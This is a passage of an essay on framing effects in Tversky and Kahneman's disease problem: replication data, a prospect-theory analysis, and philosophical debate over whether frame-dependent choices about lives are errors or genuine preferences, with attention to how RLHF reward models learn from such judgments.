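# Framing-dependent human judgments about lives: errors or genuine preferences in value learning

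## The disease problem and how machines learn from human judgments

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the options are described differently, even though the outcomes and their probabilities are the same. Psychologists have found framing effects in choices about money, medical treatment and how many people live or die. Choices about lives matter for value learning, the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what an AI system should aim at from human choices, ratings and other behaviour. If those choices change with the wording, how a system should learn from them depends on whether the change is a mistake or part of what people value.

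The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved (the gain frame), and another in terms of deaths (the loss frame). The problem became famous as the "Asian disease" problem, after a phrase in the original text that later researchers often drop.

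| | Gain frame (152 respondents) | Loss frame (155 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% |
| Gamble | A 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, with a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Chosen by 28% | A 1/3 probability that nobody will die, with a 2/3 probability of 600 deaths. Chosen by 78% |

The sure programme saves 200 people, and the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 on average. The expected number of deaths is also the same, at 400 for the sure programme and 2/3 × 600 = 400 for the gamble. Neither choice is wrong by itself. Someone who values lives linearly, so that saving 600 people is exactly three times as good as saving 200, has no reason to prefer either programme. Someone whose values are not linear can firmly prefer one without being inconsistent. For example, a person who thinks it especially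 important that somebody survives will take the sure programme.

Most people were risk-averse about lives in the gain frame, meaning they preferred the sure programme to a gamble that saves the same number on average, but most were risk-seeking in the loss frame. This reversal looks like a breach of description invariance, the principle that people should make the same choice when the same options are described in equivalent ways. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to looking at two mountains, where the taller one should not become the shorter one when the viewer moves. Both the principle and the assumption that readers understand the two wordings as equivalent are disputed.

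McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that someone who is indifferent between two options of equal expected value may choose in any pattern. If the respondents valued lives linearly, the wording would only be breaking a tie, and the result could not be called irrational. But a different epidemic question in the 1981 article suggests that most people do not value lives that way. Most respondents there disliked "a sure loss of 75 lives" more than an 80% chance of losing 100. The gamble's expected loss is 80 lives, five more than the sure loss, so anyone who simply counted expected deaths would have rejected it.

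Tversky and Kahneman also showed that playing safe with gains and gambling with losses can leave people worse off whatever happens, at least with money. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. This is good evidence that the habit can produce mistakes, but weaker evidence about the disease problem, where respondents made a single choice and had nothing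 to add up.

### How well the result has held up

The 1981 respondents answered short questionnaires in a classroom, and no lives depended on their answers. The result has nonetheless held up in much larger tests. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples, 25 in the United States and 11 elsewhere. They left out the word "Asian" and named each sample's own country. The effect, measured with Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, was d = 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. The effect is therefore real, but roughly half as large as the d = 1.13 found in the original study.

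The effect is also consistent across samples. It was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of them, and in the opposite direction in none. Samples could be as small as 80 people, so a few nonsignificant results are about what chance would produce. Klein and colleagues found no more variation between sites than they would expect from sampling error. The effect did not differ detectably between people who answered online and in a laboratory, or between those inside and outside the United States.

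In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers 42 countries during the COVID-19 outbreak, 66.2% of respondents chose the sure programme in the gain frame and 36.5% chose it in the loss frame. The gap was about 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981. It varied somewhat by country, at 41 points in Australia and a little under 19 in the Czech Republic. *Online panels in social science research* reports similar figures of 73.7% and 41.0% for paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About a quarter of those workers had seen the problem before, and the effect was no smaller among them.

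Each person saw only one wording, but if the two groups were alike to begin with, a gap of 30 points means that at least 30% of people would have chosen differently had they received the other version. The true share could be higher, since some people may switch in the opposite direction and cancel out others. People who would not have switched may well have a settled view about risk to lives that does not depend on wording, but group percentages cannot identify them.

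These results don't establish how large framing effects are in general. The preregistered study *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, with 807 participants, found a significantly smaller but still sizeable effect when the probabilities in the gamble were extreme. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, notes that experimental designs also differ. Some make both options risky, some compare one person's answers under two wordings, and some ask for rankings rather than choices. He cites a meta-analysis of 136 research reports which confirmed that framing effects exist, but whose author thought the experiments too varied to speak of "the framing effect" at all. Thirty points is a reasonable working figure for the disease problem and its close variants.

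### Prospect theory's account of the reversal

The leading explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979. It differs from the standard economic model of choice under risk in two ways. In prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as final states, and they multiply those values by decision weights that differ from the stated probabilities.

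The frame affects judgments by changing the reference point. The wording "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from a world where all 600 die and count survivors as gains, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from a world where nobody dies and count deaths as losses. The theory also includes diminishing sensitivity, which means that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before.

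Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave this a precise form. The value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity. The loss weight 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students who made choices about sums of up to $400. None of the choices involved lives, so the calculation below illustrates the theory and does not measure how anyone values a death.

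In the gain frame, the sure programme is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and the gamble is worth 1/3 × 600^0.88, or about 93, so the sure programme is better. In the loss frame, leaving aside the loss weight, the sure programme has a badness of 400^0.88, or about 195, and the gamble has a badness of 2/3 × 600^0.88, or about 186, so the gamble is better.

Restoring the loss weight of 2.25 turns 195 into about 439 and 186 into about 418, so the gamble is still less bad by the same proportion. Every outcome in the loss frame is either a loss or zero, so the weight multiplies both options and cancels out of the comparison. Within prospect theory, the reversal in the disease problem therefore comes from the curvature of the value function together with the shift in reference point, not from losses hurting more than gains please. Loss aversion matters when a single choice mixes gains with losses.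 In the 1992 experiment, for example, people wanted a possible win of about $61 before they would accept an even chance of losing $25.

The direction of the result does not depend on the exponent being 0.88. The sure gain beats the gamble when 200^a is greater than a third of 600^a, which simplifies to 3 > 3^a and holds for every exponent a below 1. In the loss frame, the same exponents favour the gamble. With an exponent of exactly 1, the valuation is linear and both comparisons are ties.

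Curvature alone does leave something out. It makes the sure programme about 14% better than the gamble in the gain frame, but only 5% worse in the loss frame, while the 1981 respondents were, if anything, more lopsided when they read about deaths. This is where decision weights come in. The 1992 formula for them is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It turns the 1/3 chance of saving everyone into a weight of about 0.34, which is practically no change. It turns the 2/3 chance of 600 deaths into a weight of about 0.56, which makes the gamble look a good deal less threatening.

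| | Sure programme | Gamble, using stated probabilities | Gamble, using 1992 decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame (value) | 106 | 93 | 94 |
| Loss frame (badness, before the loss weight) | 195 | 186 | 157 |

Decision weights matter even more in the question about 75 and 100 lives. Curvature alone predicts the wrong choice, because it makes the 80% chance of losing 100 lives slightly worse than the sure loss of 75, with a badness of 46 compared to about 45. Decision weights lower the gamble's badness to about 38, so the theory correctly predicts that most respondents choose the gamble. Both parts of the theory therefore seem necessary to explain choices about lives, even though curvature alone can begin to produce the reversal in the disease problem.

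The disease problem compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the pattern exists within individuals. In a 1992 study of 25 students, every student was mostly risk-averse about gains and mostly risk-seeking about losses when the chance of winning or losing was at least half. The study used different bets for gains and losses, rather than one bet worded two ways, but it shows that one person can easily hold both attitudes, as prospect theory requires.

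These equations describe only choices. They fit equally well whether a person whose value function bends in this way is misperceiving the stakes or actually cares about outcomes relative to a starting point.

### How a machine learns from such choices

Many current AI systems learn partly from human comparisons, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, people see two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores each response. Then the developers train the AI system to produce responses that score highly. The reward model stands in for the people, so the system will pursue whatever the model has learned about their preferences, right or wrong.

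Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set out the usual one, a logistic rule that researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

People are more likely to choose the higher-scoring response when the difference in score is larger. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably they do so. At β = 0 they choose at random whatever the scores. If A scores one point higher than B, people choose A about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Developers usually use one fixed value of β for all people and questions.

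Suppose that a health ministry asks an AI system which programme to adopt, and that the people who supplied its training data answered like Tversky and Kahneman's students. In the gain frame, 72% preferred the sure programme. Under the logistic rule, this means that β times the sure programme's score advantage is +0.94. In the loss frame, only 22% preferred it, which gives −1.27. A reward model that looks only at outcomes and probabilities must assign the same score difference in both frames, so it cannot fit both results.

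Carelessness can't explain the conflict under this model either. Under the logistic rule, noise pulls choices towards an even split but never past it, because the response with the higher score gets more than half of the choices for any β above zero. Yet the reversal does cross 50%, both in 1981 and in the larger surveys. Horter and colleagues observe that a fixed β treats every departure from the scores as uniform random noise, so it can't represent an influence that pushes people consistently in one direction.

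A reward model for a language model can fit people's conflicting judgments because its input includes the wording of the problem. It can learn to score the sure programme highly when the request describes people being saved and poorly when it describes deaths. This fits the data very well, but it also builds the framing effect into the system. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that language models do take on human cognitive biases from their training. If the training data contained only one of the wordings, it would show no conflict, and the model might apply that wording's answer to the other.

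### Reproduce, average or correct

Designers can let such a system reproduce the pattern, so that it recommends the sure programme to an official who asks about lives saved and the gamble to one who asks about deaths. This makes sense if people can legitimately respond to the wording, or if designers should not overrule the people whose judgments they collect. But it also assumes that the frame a user picks is the right one for that user's decision, which is a problem when two officials describe the same outbreak differently.

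Or they can average over the frames by collecting judgments under both wordings and fitting one set of scores to all of them. In an equal mix of the 1981 answers, 47% favour the sure programme, so the two programmes' fitted scores would be nearly equal. Averaging assumes that neither frame shows what people want better than the other, and that the two frames distort a real preference by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions. The result also depends on the chosen mix. With two gain-frame judgments for every loss-frame judgment, the sure programme would come out ahead, at about 55%.

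Correcting the pattern, usually called debiasing, means changing the judgments, or the way the system learns from them, to remove the effect of a presumed error. In a recent method, Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely it is that each comparison reflects a cognitive bias, then lower β for those that seem biased so that they count for less. They explicitly assume that people have true preferences which a bias can hide. Their leading example, the Linda problem, suits that assumption. Most people judge that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Probability theory rules that out, so it is clear which judgments to discount.

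The options in the disease problem save the same expected number of lives, so a designer who corrects people's choices towards that number gets a tie and still does not know which option to recommend. The designer also has to identify a normative frame, the wording (if there is one) in which people's choices show what they should choose. Description invariance does not identify that frame. It implies that at least one of the two majority answers must change, but not which one, and it implies even this only if both groups of respondents were answering the same question.

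## When two wordings of the same deaths may rationally get different answers

The case for calling the reversal an error rests on description invariance, which many researchers treat as beyond dispute. But two conflicting answers only prove that somebody chose badly if certain other things are also true, and McKenzie and colleagues argue that researchers usually leave these unstated. For the disease problem, the full argument looks like this:

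1. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome, and readers understand them that way.
2. Readers learn nothing else that bears on the decision from the choice of wording.
3. A rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or values them exactly equally.
4. The person does not value these two programmes exactly equally.
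5. So anyone who would take the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other would be making at least one wrong choice.

Answers to the question about 75 and 100 lives suggest that most people are not exactly indifferent. The premises about equivalence, information and completeness are all disputed.

### Whether readers see the same outcome

The usual description of the sure programme is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and "400 people will die" leaves out the other 200, while the description of the gamble covers everyone in both frames. Most readers probably infer correctly what happens to the rest. But as Claus explains in *Framing effects as a semantic puzzle*, a reader could instead guess that some of the unmentioned 400 will survive, or that some of the unmentioned 200 will die.

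Such guesses would make both of the usual answers sensible. Suppose a reader expects the true figure to be 50 higher than the stated one. In the gain frame, the reader then expects the sure programme to save 250 people, compared with an average of 200 for the gamble. In the loss frame, the reader expects it to lead to 450 deaths, compared with an average of 400 for the gamble. The reader is therefore answering two different problems, and is right to choose the sure programme in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

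Some experiments support this explanation. In 1995 the psychologist Anton Kühberger completed the description of the sure programme to read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and the framing effect disappeared. The political scientist James Druckman got the same result in 2001 with "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". As Kühberger notes in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023), Druckman's sentence contains both outcomes and both emotionally loaded words, so it's unclear which addition removed the effect.

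In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel asked people how they had read the numbers. In one experiment 64% said they had read them as "at least" rather than "exactly" or "at most", and only these people showed the usual framing effect. In two other experiments he put the word "exactly" before the numbers, and the effect disappeared.

Claus finds two weaknesses in the question about readings. It did not offer "about 200" as an answer, although round numbers are often used as estimates. People also answered it straight after choosing a programme, so some may have picked whichever reading justified their choice. In her own experiment, Claus offered four readings and put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question. In her preliminary results, 79% of people reported an exact reading and only 6% reported "at least", and those with an exact reading still showed a framing effect. Another team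 found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" in the text, which directly conflicts with Mandel's result.

McKenzie and colleagues do not think that framing effects are errors, but they think this defence of them has limited force. People show a similar pattern when they choose between sums of money, and hardly anybody would read a sure gain of a stated sum as a gain of at least that sum. Misreading the numbers might contribute to the result for lives, but it can't be the whole explanation if a similar pattern appears where hardly anybody misreads them.

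The linguist Bart Geurts objects to equivalence on different grounds. If two phrases mean the same thing, swapping one for the other should not change the meaning of a sentence that contains them. But "It's good that 200 people survived" and "It's good that 400 people died" seem to contradict each other, even when both refer to the same 600 people. Geurts explains that when we call an outcome good, we compare it with better and worse alternatives. Praising the survival of 200 people suggests a comparison with fewer survivors, while praising 400 deaths sounds as if more deaths would have been better still.

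This is a real difference in meaning, but it's hard to see why it should affect which programme a health ministry adopts. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a difference in meaning doesn't obviously matter to rational choice unless it gives people different information. A minister who knows that 200 people will live and 400 will die under either description learns nothing more about the programme from one description sounding odd after "It's good that".

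### What happens when the descriptions are complete

The early experiments with complete descriptions typically had fewer than 100 people, and larger ones have found different results. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) varied what people read about each option. A description could include only the good side (200 saved), only the bad side (400 not saved), or both. Three descriptions of the sure option and three of the gamble make nine combinations in each frame, so there are 81 ways to compare a gain frame with a loss frame. They tested all 81 on 906 online participants and 521 students.

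DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. He recruited them to resemble the national population in most respects, but they were better educated. Each person saw one combination and made four choices, about an infectious disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives his results for four of the comparisons, pooled over the four scenarios. For simplicity, it uses the numbers from the original disease problem.

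| What people read | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording: one side of the sure option ("200 saved" or "400 die"), both sides of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
| Complete wording: both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Gain frame: "200 saved" or "2/3 chance that none are saved". Loss frame: "400 die" or "1/3 chance that none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |
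| Gain frame: "400 not saved" or "1/3 chance that 600 are saved". Loss frame: "200 do not die" or "2/3 chance that 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

Selective descriptions can therefore triple the usual framing effect or reverse it. DeKay and Dou predict these changes with a simple score. A description gets +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side, and 0 if it mentions both. People's preference for the gamble depends on the gamble's score minus the sure option's score. With the standard wording, this difference is 0 − 1 = −1 in the gain frame and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the loss frame, so the gamble should be more popular in the loss frame. In the third row of the table, the difference goes from −2 to +2, so the effect should be even larger. With complete descriptions, the difference is 0 in both frames, so there should be no effect.

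But the effect did not disappear when the descriptions were complete. It was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios, and it was measured in 477 people, many more than in earlier studies. Those readers didn't have to guess at missing information, because they knew what would happen to everyone under either option. So the equivalence premise can't be the only weak point in the argument, since wording changes about 10% of choices on balance even when the premise holds.

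However, the majority choice no longer reversed. With complete descriptions, 75% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 65% chose it in the loss frame. Even with the standard wording, slightly less than half of this sample gambled in the loss frame. A value-learning system that used complete descriptions would still receive frame-dependent judgments, but most people would favour the same option under both wordings. Only one of the four scenarios was about human lives, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the disease problem.

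The evidence is less clear about why complete descriptions shrink the effect. They remove uncertainty about the people who go unmentioned, but they also make readers look at both the good and the bad side. DeKay shows that the simplest versions of these two explanations predict the same choices in all 18 conditions. One result counts against misreading as the cause. Leaving out half of the gamble's description moved people's choices nearly twice as much as leaving out half of the sure option's. If misreading were responsible, the sure option's description should have mattered more, because Mandel had found that more people read "at least" into the sure option than into the gamble.

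It therefore seems likely that many people understand that 400 people die when 200 of 600 are saved, and that the wording changes which of these facts they pay attention to. This makes the usual answers harder to defend, because these people are giving different answers to a single problem that they understand.

The 10-point effect that remains may also come from the language. In the complete gain frame, the sure option's downside is worded as "400 people will not be saved", and the gamble's as "no people will be saved". DeKay could account for the remaining effect by assuming that the first phrase has a milder impact than the second. His best-fitting model gives the first phrase a score of −0.23 instead of −1. He had not registered this model in advance, but it also fitted the two earlier samples well. If the model is correct, some people's choices depend on the tone of a negative phrase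 even when they have all the facts, which is hard to regard as a considered view about how to value lives.

### What people can learn from a choice of words

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a four-ounce cup holding two ounces of water. The cup is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full, and a listener who knows this can learn something about the cup's history from the phrase.

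Listeners seem to use such clues. In one experiment, each participant sat in front of a full cup and an empty cup. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other, then asked some to place "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table and others to place "a half-empty cup" there. Both cups now held the same amount of water, but people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started out full.

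The choice of words can also reveal what a speaker thinks. In a 1989 study, people playing research supervisors gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie later gave participants background information about a very strong or a very weak team and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants mentioned successes more often when the team was strong. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker rates the team highly, and it isn't irrational to let that affect the budget.

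An experiment about a basketball player who makes 40% of his shots, and therefore misses 60%, tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. One group rated the player more highly when the description mentioned shots made rather than shots missed. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and gave lower estimates after reading about shots made. A third group read a complete description of the player (40% made, 60% missed) along with one of the second group's estimates. Their ratings showed a similar difference depending on which estimate they saw, even though everyone read the same description of the player. People who knew basketball were much less sensitive to the wording, presumably because they already knew what a typical player does, but they were no less sensitive to wording in a medical example.

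Someone who ignored the wording in cases like these would be throwing away evidence. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established whether this also justifies the usual answers to the disease problem. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same frame. An official who talks about deaths may be hinting that this outbreak is worse than most, but that would be equally true for the sure programme and the gamble. The usual answers would be justified only if people learned something from "saved" that favours the sure programme in particular, and something from "die" that favours the gamble.

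The standard wording describes only the good side of the sure programme in the gain frame and only its bad side in the loss frame, but it describes both sides of the gamble in both frames. People might take the one-sided description as advice for or against the sure programme, which could make it rational to answer differently in the two frames. Claus describes a theory of this kind, in which speakers choose a frame to steer listeners towards a conclusion. This explanation also fits an experiment in which Kühberger and a colleague had people judge each option separately. Kühberger reports that the wording changed people's view of the sure option but had little effect on their view of the gamble.

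This is still only a possibility, because ordinary emphasis would produce the same results without anyone inferring a recommendation. A defender of the information account would have to show that officials talk about lives saved when they have good reason to favour the safer programme, and that people notice this. Even if this were true, it would justify following the wording only when an informed speaker had chosen it. In an experiment, chance decides which version each person receives, so the wording gives no information about the programmes.

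### Preferences that do not rank every pair

The completeness premise requires a person to prefer one of the programmes or to value them exactly equally, so it rules out having no ranking. Exact equality and the lack of a ranking can look the same, because in both cases the person might choose either programme. Slightly improving one programme tells them apart, because a person who valued the two equally would now prefer the improved one, while a person with no ranking might still have none.

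Suppose the sure programme now saves 201 people instead of 200. Someone who valued the original programmes exactly equally must now prefer the sure one, since any improvement breaks a perfect tie. But someone who had no ranking may agree that saving 201 people is better than saving 200 and still be unable to say whether a certain 201 is better than a one-third chance of saving 600. That person could take the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other without either choice going against anything they value.

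McKenzie and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete in this way, and that this is not irrational. Someone with complete preferences would have an exact price for everything, and might definitely buy a hat at one price and definitely refuse it at a cent more. Most people do not have such exact prices. They might value the hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, and rationality does not require them to be more precise.

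They call this value imprecision and give a numerical example. Suppose you judge options by two qualities and consider the first between two and three times as important as the second. Let w be the weight of the first quality and 1 the weight of the second. An option that scores 5 on both is worth 5w + 5, and an option that scores 4 and 6 is worth 4w + 6. The difference, w − 1, is positive for every w between 2 and 3, so the first option is definitely better. But if the second option scores 4 and 7.5, the difference is w − 2.5, which is negative when w is 2 and positive when w is 3, so your values don't determine which option is better.

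The disease problem could work similarly. A person might care about the number of survivors, the guarantee that somebody survives, and the chance that nobody dies. Suppose they think the guarantee and the chance are each worth somewhere between 10 and 40 extra lives saved. The sure programme offers the guarantee and the gamble offers the chance, so the sure programme might be up to 30 lives better or worse than the gamble. One more survivor under either programme would not decide between them.

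If imprecision explains the framing effect, the effect should disappear once one programme is clearly better than the other, for example because it saves 31 more people. Experimenters can test this prediction. Kühberger describes a large set of framing experiments that varied many features of the problem and included some options with unequal expected values. The effect averaged about 26 percentage points and persisted under almost all the variations. This makes it unlikely that the wording only breaks exact ties, although this average cannot show how large an improvement people would need before they ignored the wording.

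Incomplete preferences also do not excuse every combination of choices. The earlier example with money, where most people chose a pair of bets that left them $10 worse off either way, has an equivalent with lives. Suppose a ministry faces two outbreaks that each threaten 1,000 people. Its staff describe the first in terms of lives saved. The ministry can save 240 people for certain or take a 25% chance of saving all 1,000. They describe the second in terms of deaths. The ministry can accept 750 certain deaths or take a 75% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 25% chance of none.

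If the ministry takes the sure option for the first outbreak and gambles on the second, it has a 25% chance of saving 1,240 people in total and a 75% chance of saving 240. If it does the opposite, it has a 25% chance of saving 1,250 and a 75% chance of saving 250. The opposite policy saves ten more people at the same odds, so even someone with incomplete preferences can see that it is better.

McKenzie and colleagues accept that such pairs of choices are errors. They doubt that the errors matter much outside the laboratory, because experimenters chose the amounts carefully to produce them and people often stick to an arbitrary first answer when a similar question comes up later. They also suggest that people may play safe with gains and gamble with losses only when given explicit numbers, which everyday choices often lack. These doubts are reasonable for everyday life but less reassuring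 for public health, where officials work with explicit numbers and different people may write up each outbreak in their own way.

### When two wordings appeal to different values

Imprecision explains why either answer might be acceptable, but not why the wording pushes people in a consistent direction. Another source of incomplete preferences, which McKenzie and colleagues call value conflict, could explain this. A person may accept two ways of judging the options and have no rule for what to do when the two conflict. Their example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, is a student torn between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. Each of the student's values clearly supports a different choice.

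In the disease problem, one reasonable goal is to guarantee that some people survive, which favours the sure programme. Another is to keep open the chance that everyone survives, which favours the gamble. Describing the outcomes as people saved might bring the first goal to mind, while describing them as deaths might bring up the second. McKenzie and colleagues presented experiment participants with an argument like this to see whether it would change their view of their own choices.

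The psychological theory called fuzzy-trace theory gives some support to the idea that the two wordings make people think about different goals. According to the theory, people make such decisions from a rough summary of the options and largely ignore the numbers. As Claus explains, the summary of the gain frame is a choice between saving some people and saving either some or none, which makes the sure programme look better. In the loss frame, it is a choice between some people dying and either some or none dying, which makes the gamble look better. When researchers removed all the numbers and gave people only these summaries, they still found a strong framing effect. Prospect theory can't easily explain this, because its value function needs numbers.

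The theory has its own problems. Claus finds it somewhat arbitrary that the theory treats a one-third chance of saving all 600 people as a chance of saving "some" rather than "all". DeKay notes that none of the versions he tested predicts a framing effect when the descriptions are complete. Even if the theory is right, it explains only what people pay attention to. A person who thinks only about whether some people will be saved may be acting on a value they hold, or may have overlooked the other 400.

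A study of vaccine policy gives clearer evidence that wording can change the principle people apply. In *How Do People Value Life?*, participants rated how acceptable different ways of allocating vaccines were during a flu epidemic. When they read about lives saved, they judged the policies by the years of life gained. When they read about lives lost, they also considered how long the beneficiaries had already lived, and gave priority to the young.

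Young people usually have more years ahead of them, so these principles often agree, but not always. Suppose a 30-year-old with a serious illness and a healthy 60-year-old can each expect to live another 20 years. Counting the years gained makes them equal, while counting the years already lived favours the 30-year-old, who has had fewer. Bioethicists still disagree about which measure to use, so we cannot dismiss either answer as an arithmetic mistake.

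If people actually hold both principles, the designer of a value-learning system who collects ratings under only one wording will miss one of them. But the study shows only that people apply a different principle when the wording changes, and they might reject one of the two after comparing them. The participants also rated policies that involved no gamble, so we can't infer from their ratings which values, if any, explain the choices in the disease problem.

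### Bermúdez's case for rational framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under two descriptions even when you know that they describe the same thing. One of his examples, which Kühberger also discusses, is the Greek king Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon can see the killing as following Artemis's will, which seems better than failing his fleet, or as murdering his daughter, which seems worse, even though he knows that both describe the same act.

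Each description of Agamemnon's act draws attention to a genuine reason, so Bermúdez does not think Agamemnon is confused. Anyone who saw the act in only one way would overlook something important. McKenzie and colleagues describe Bermúdez as holding that a rational person facing such a conflict needs to be able to move between perspectives, think critically about what they have in common and consider where they differ. A person who does this well may still have preferences that depend on the description, at least until the conflict is resolved.

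An obvious reply is that Agamemnon may prefer the sacrifice as far as his duty to the goddess is concerned, and prefer to refuse as far as his duty to his daughter is concerned. Each preference sets some considerations aside, so neither is his preference all things considered, and description invariance can be understood as a rule about all-things-considered preferences. On this view, Agamemnon's case is another example of incomplete preferences, not a rational exception to the rule, because he has two strong reasons that he has not yet managed to weigh against each other.

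I find this reply convincing as an account of Agamemnon's situation, but it doesn't show that framing effects are always errors. If he never manages to weigh the two reasons, he has no overall preference that his choice could violate. In that case, a designer should interpret "Better than failing the fleet" as evidence of one thing he cares about, not as his final verdict.

Kühberger raises a different objection. He distinguishes frames that emphasise different aspects of an issue from frames that describe it equivalently. Calling government aid to the poor a humanitarian act or a public expense emphasises different aspects of it, and he thinks Agamemnon's dilemma is similar, since divine command and murder are different features of the act. But saying that a project has a 70% chance of success is equivalent to saying that it has a 30% chance of failure. Kühberger thinks different preferences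 would be much harder to defend in that case, even though he also rejects the general view that framing effects show people to be irrational.

As McKenzie and colleagues point out, Bermúdez applies his argument to problems of self-control, fairness and cooperation, not to simple risky choices like the disease problem, and it would take much more work to show that any particular framing effect comes from the kind of flexible thinking he has in mind. The disease problem also fits his argument poorly because Agamemnon has both descriptions in view, while each of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents saw only one. They may have responded to a real value, but they could not compare it with whatever the other wording would have brought to mind.

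Extending the argument to the disease problem therefore requires saying which values "saved" and "die" bring to mind, and why those values bear on the choice. Plausible candidates include the guarantee of some survivors, the chance of losing nobody, and the moral difference between causing deaths and allowing them.

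## Whether the pattern reflects a moral aversion to causing deaths

Most people think it is worse to drown someone than to jog past someone who is drowning, although one person dies either way. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. It might explain why people's answers to the disease problem change with the framing. "400 people will die" can make the sure programme sound like the cause of 400 deaths, while "200 people will be saved" makes it sound like a rescue. If so, people whose answers change may be applying a serious moral principle to what they take to be two different situations.

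The principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it is controversial. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject it. Their opponents almost universally disagree with them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. If the consequentialists are right, it is hard to object to bombing civilians whenever that would reduce total deaths in a war.

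Philosophers also disagree about where the line between doing and allowing harm falls. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, compares several accounts, including one based on whether the agent acted or stood by, and others based on what would have happened without the agent. For the disease problem, it is enough to use a simple version that Dreisbach (2012), in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, takes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. You do harm if it happens because of something you did, and you allow harm if it happens because you didn't do something you could have done.

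### Causing harm and causing a loss

Prospect theory relies on a different distinction, between losses and forgone gains. A loss or a gain is a change in how someone fares compared with a reference point, whereas doing and allowing concern what the agent contributed to that change. All four combinations are possible:

| | You do it | You allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers a loss | You push a swimmer under the water | You leave a swimmer to drown |
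| Someone misses a gain | You tear up a cheque on its way to a prizewinner | You don't tell a friend about a prize they could claim |

In life-and-death cases, the distinction between doing and allowing is harder to separate from the distinction between losses and gains. Killing takes away a life the victim would have kept, while failing to rescue can look like denying a benefit to someone who was already going to die. Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, used this overlap to argue that judgments about doing and allowing may only be judgments about losses and gains.

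She targeted a pair of cases that Quinn adapted from Philippa Foot. In one, you can save either five people from drowning or one person elsewhere. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Quinn judged that you may save the five in the first case but not in the second, and he thought that people who agree with him implicitly accept that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

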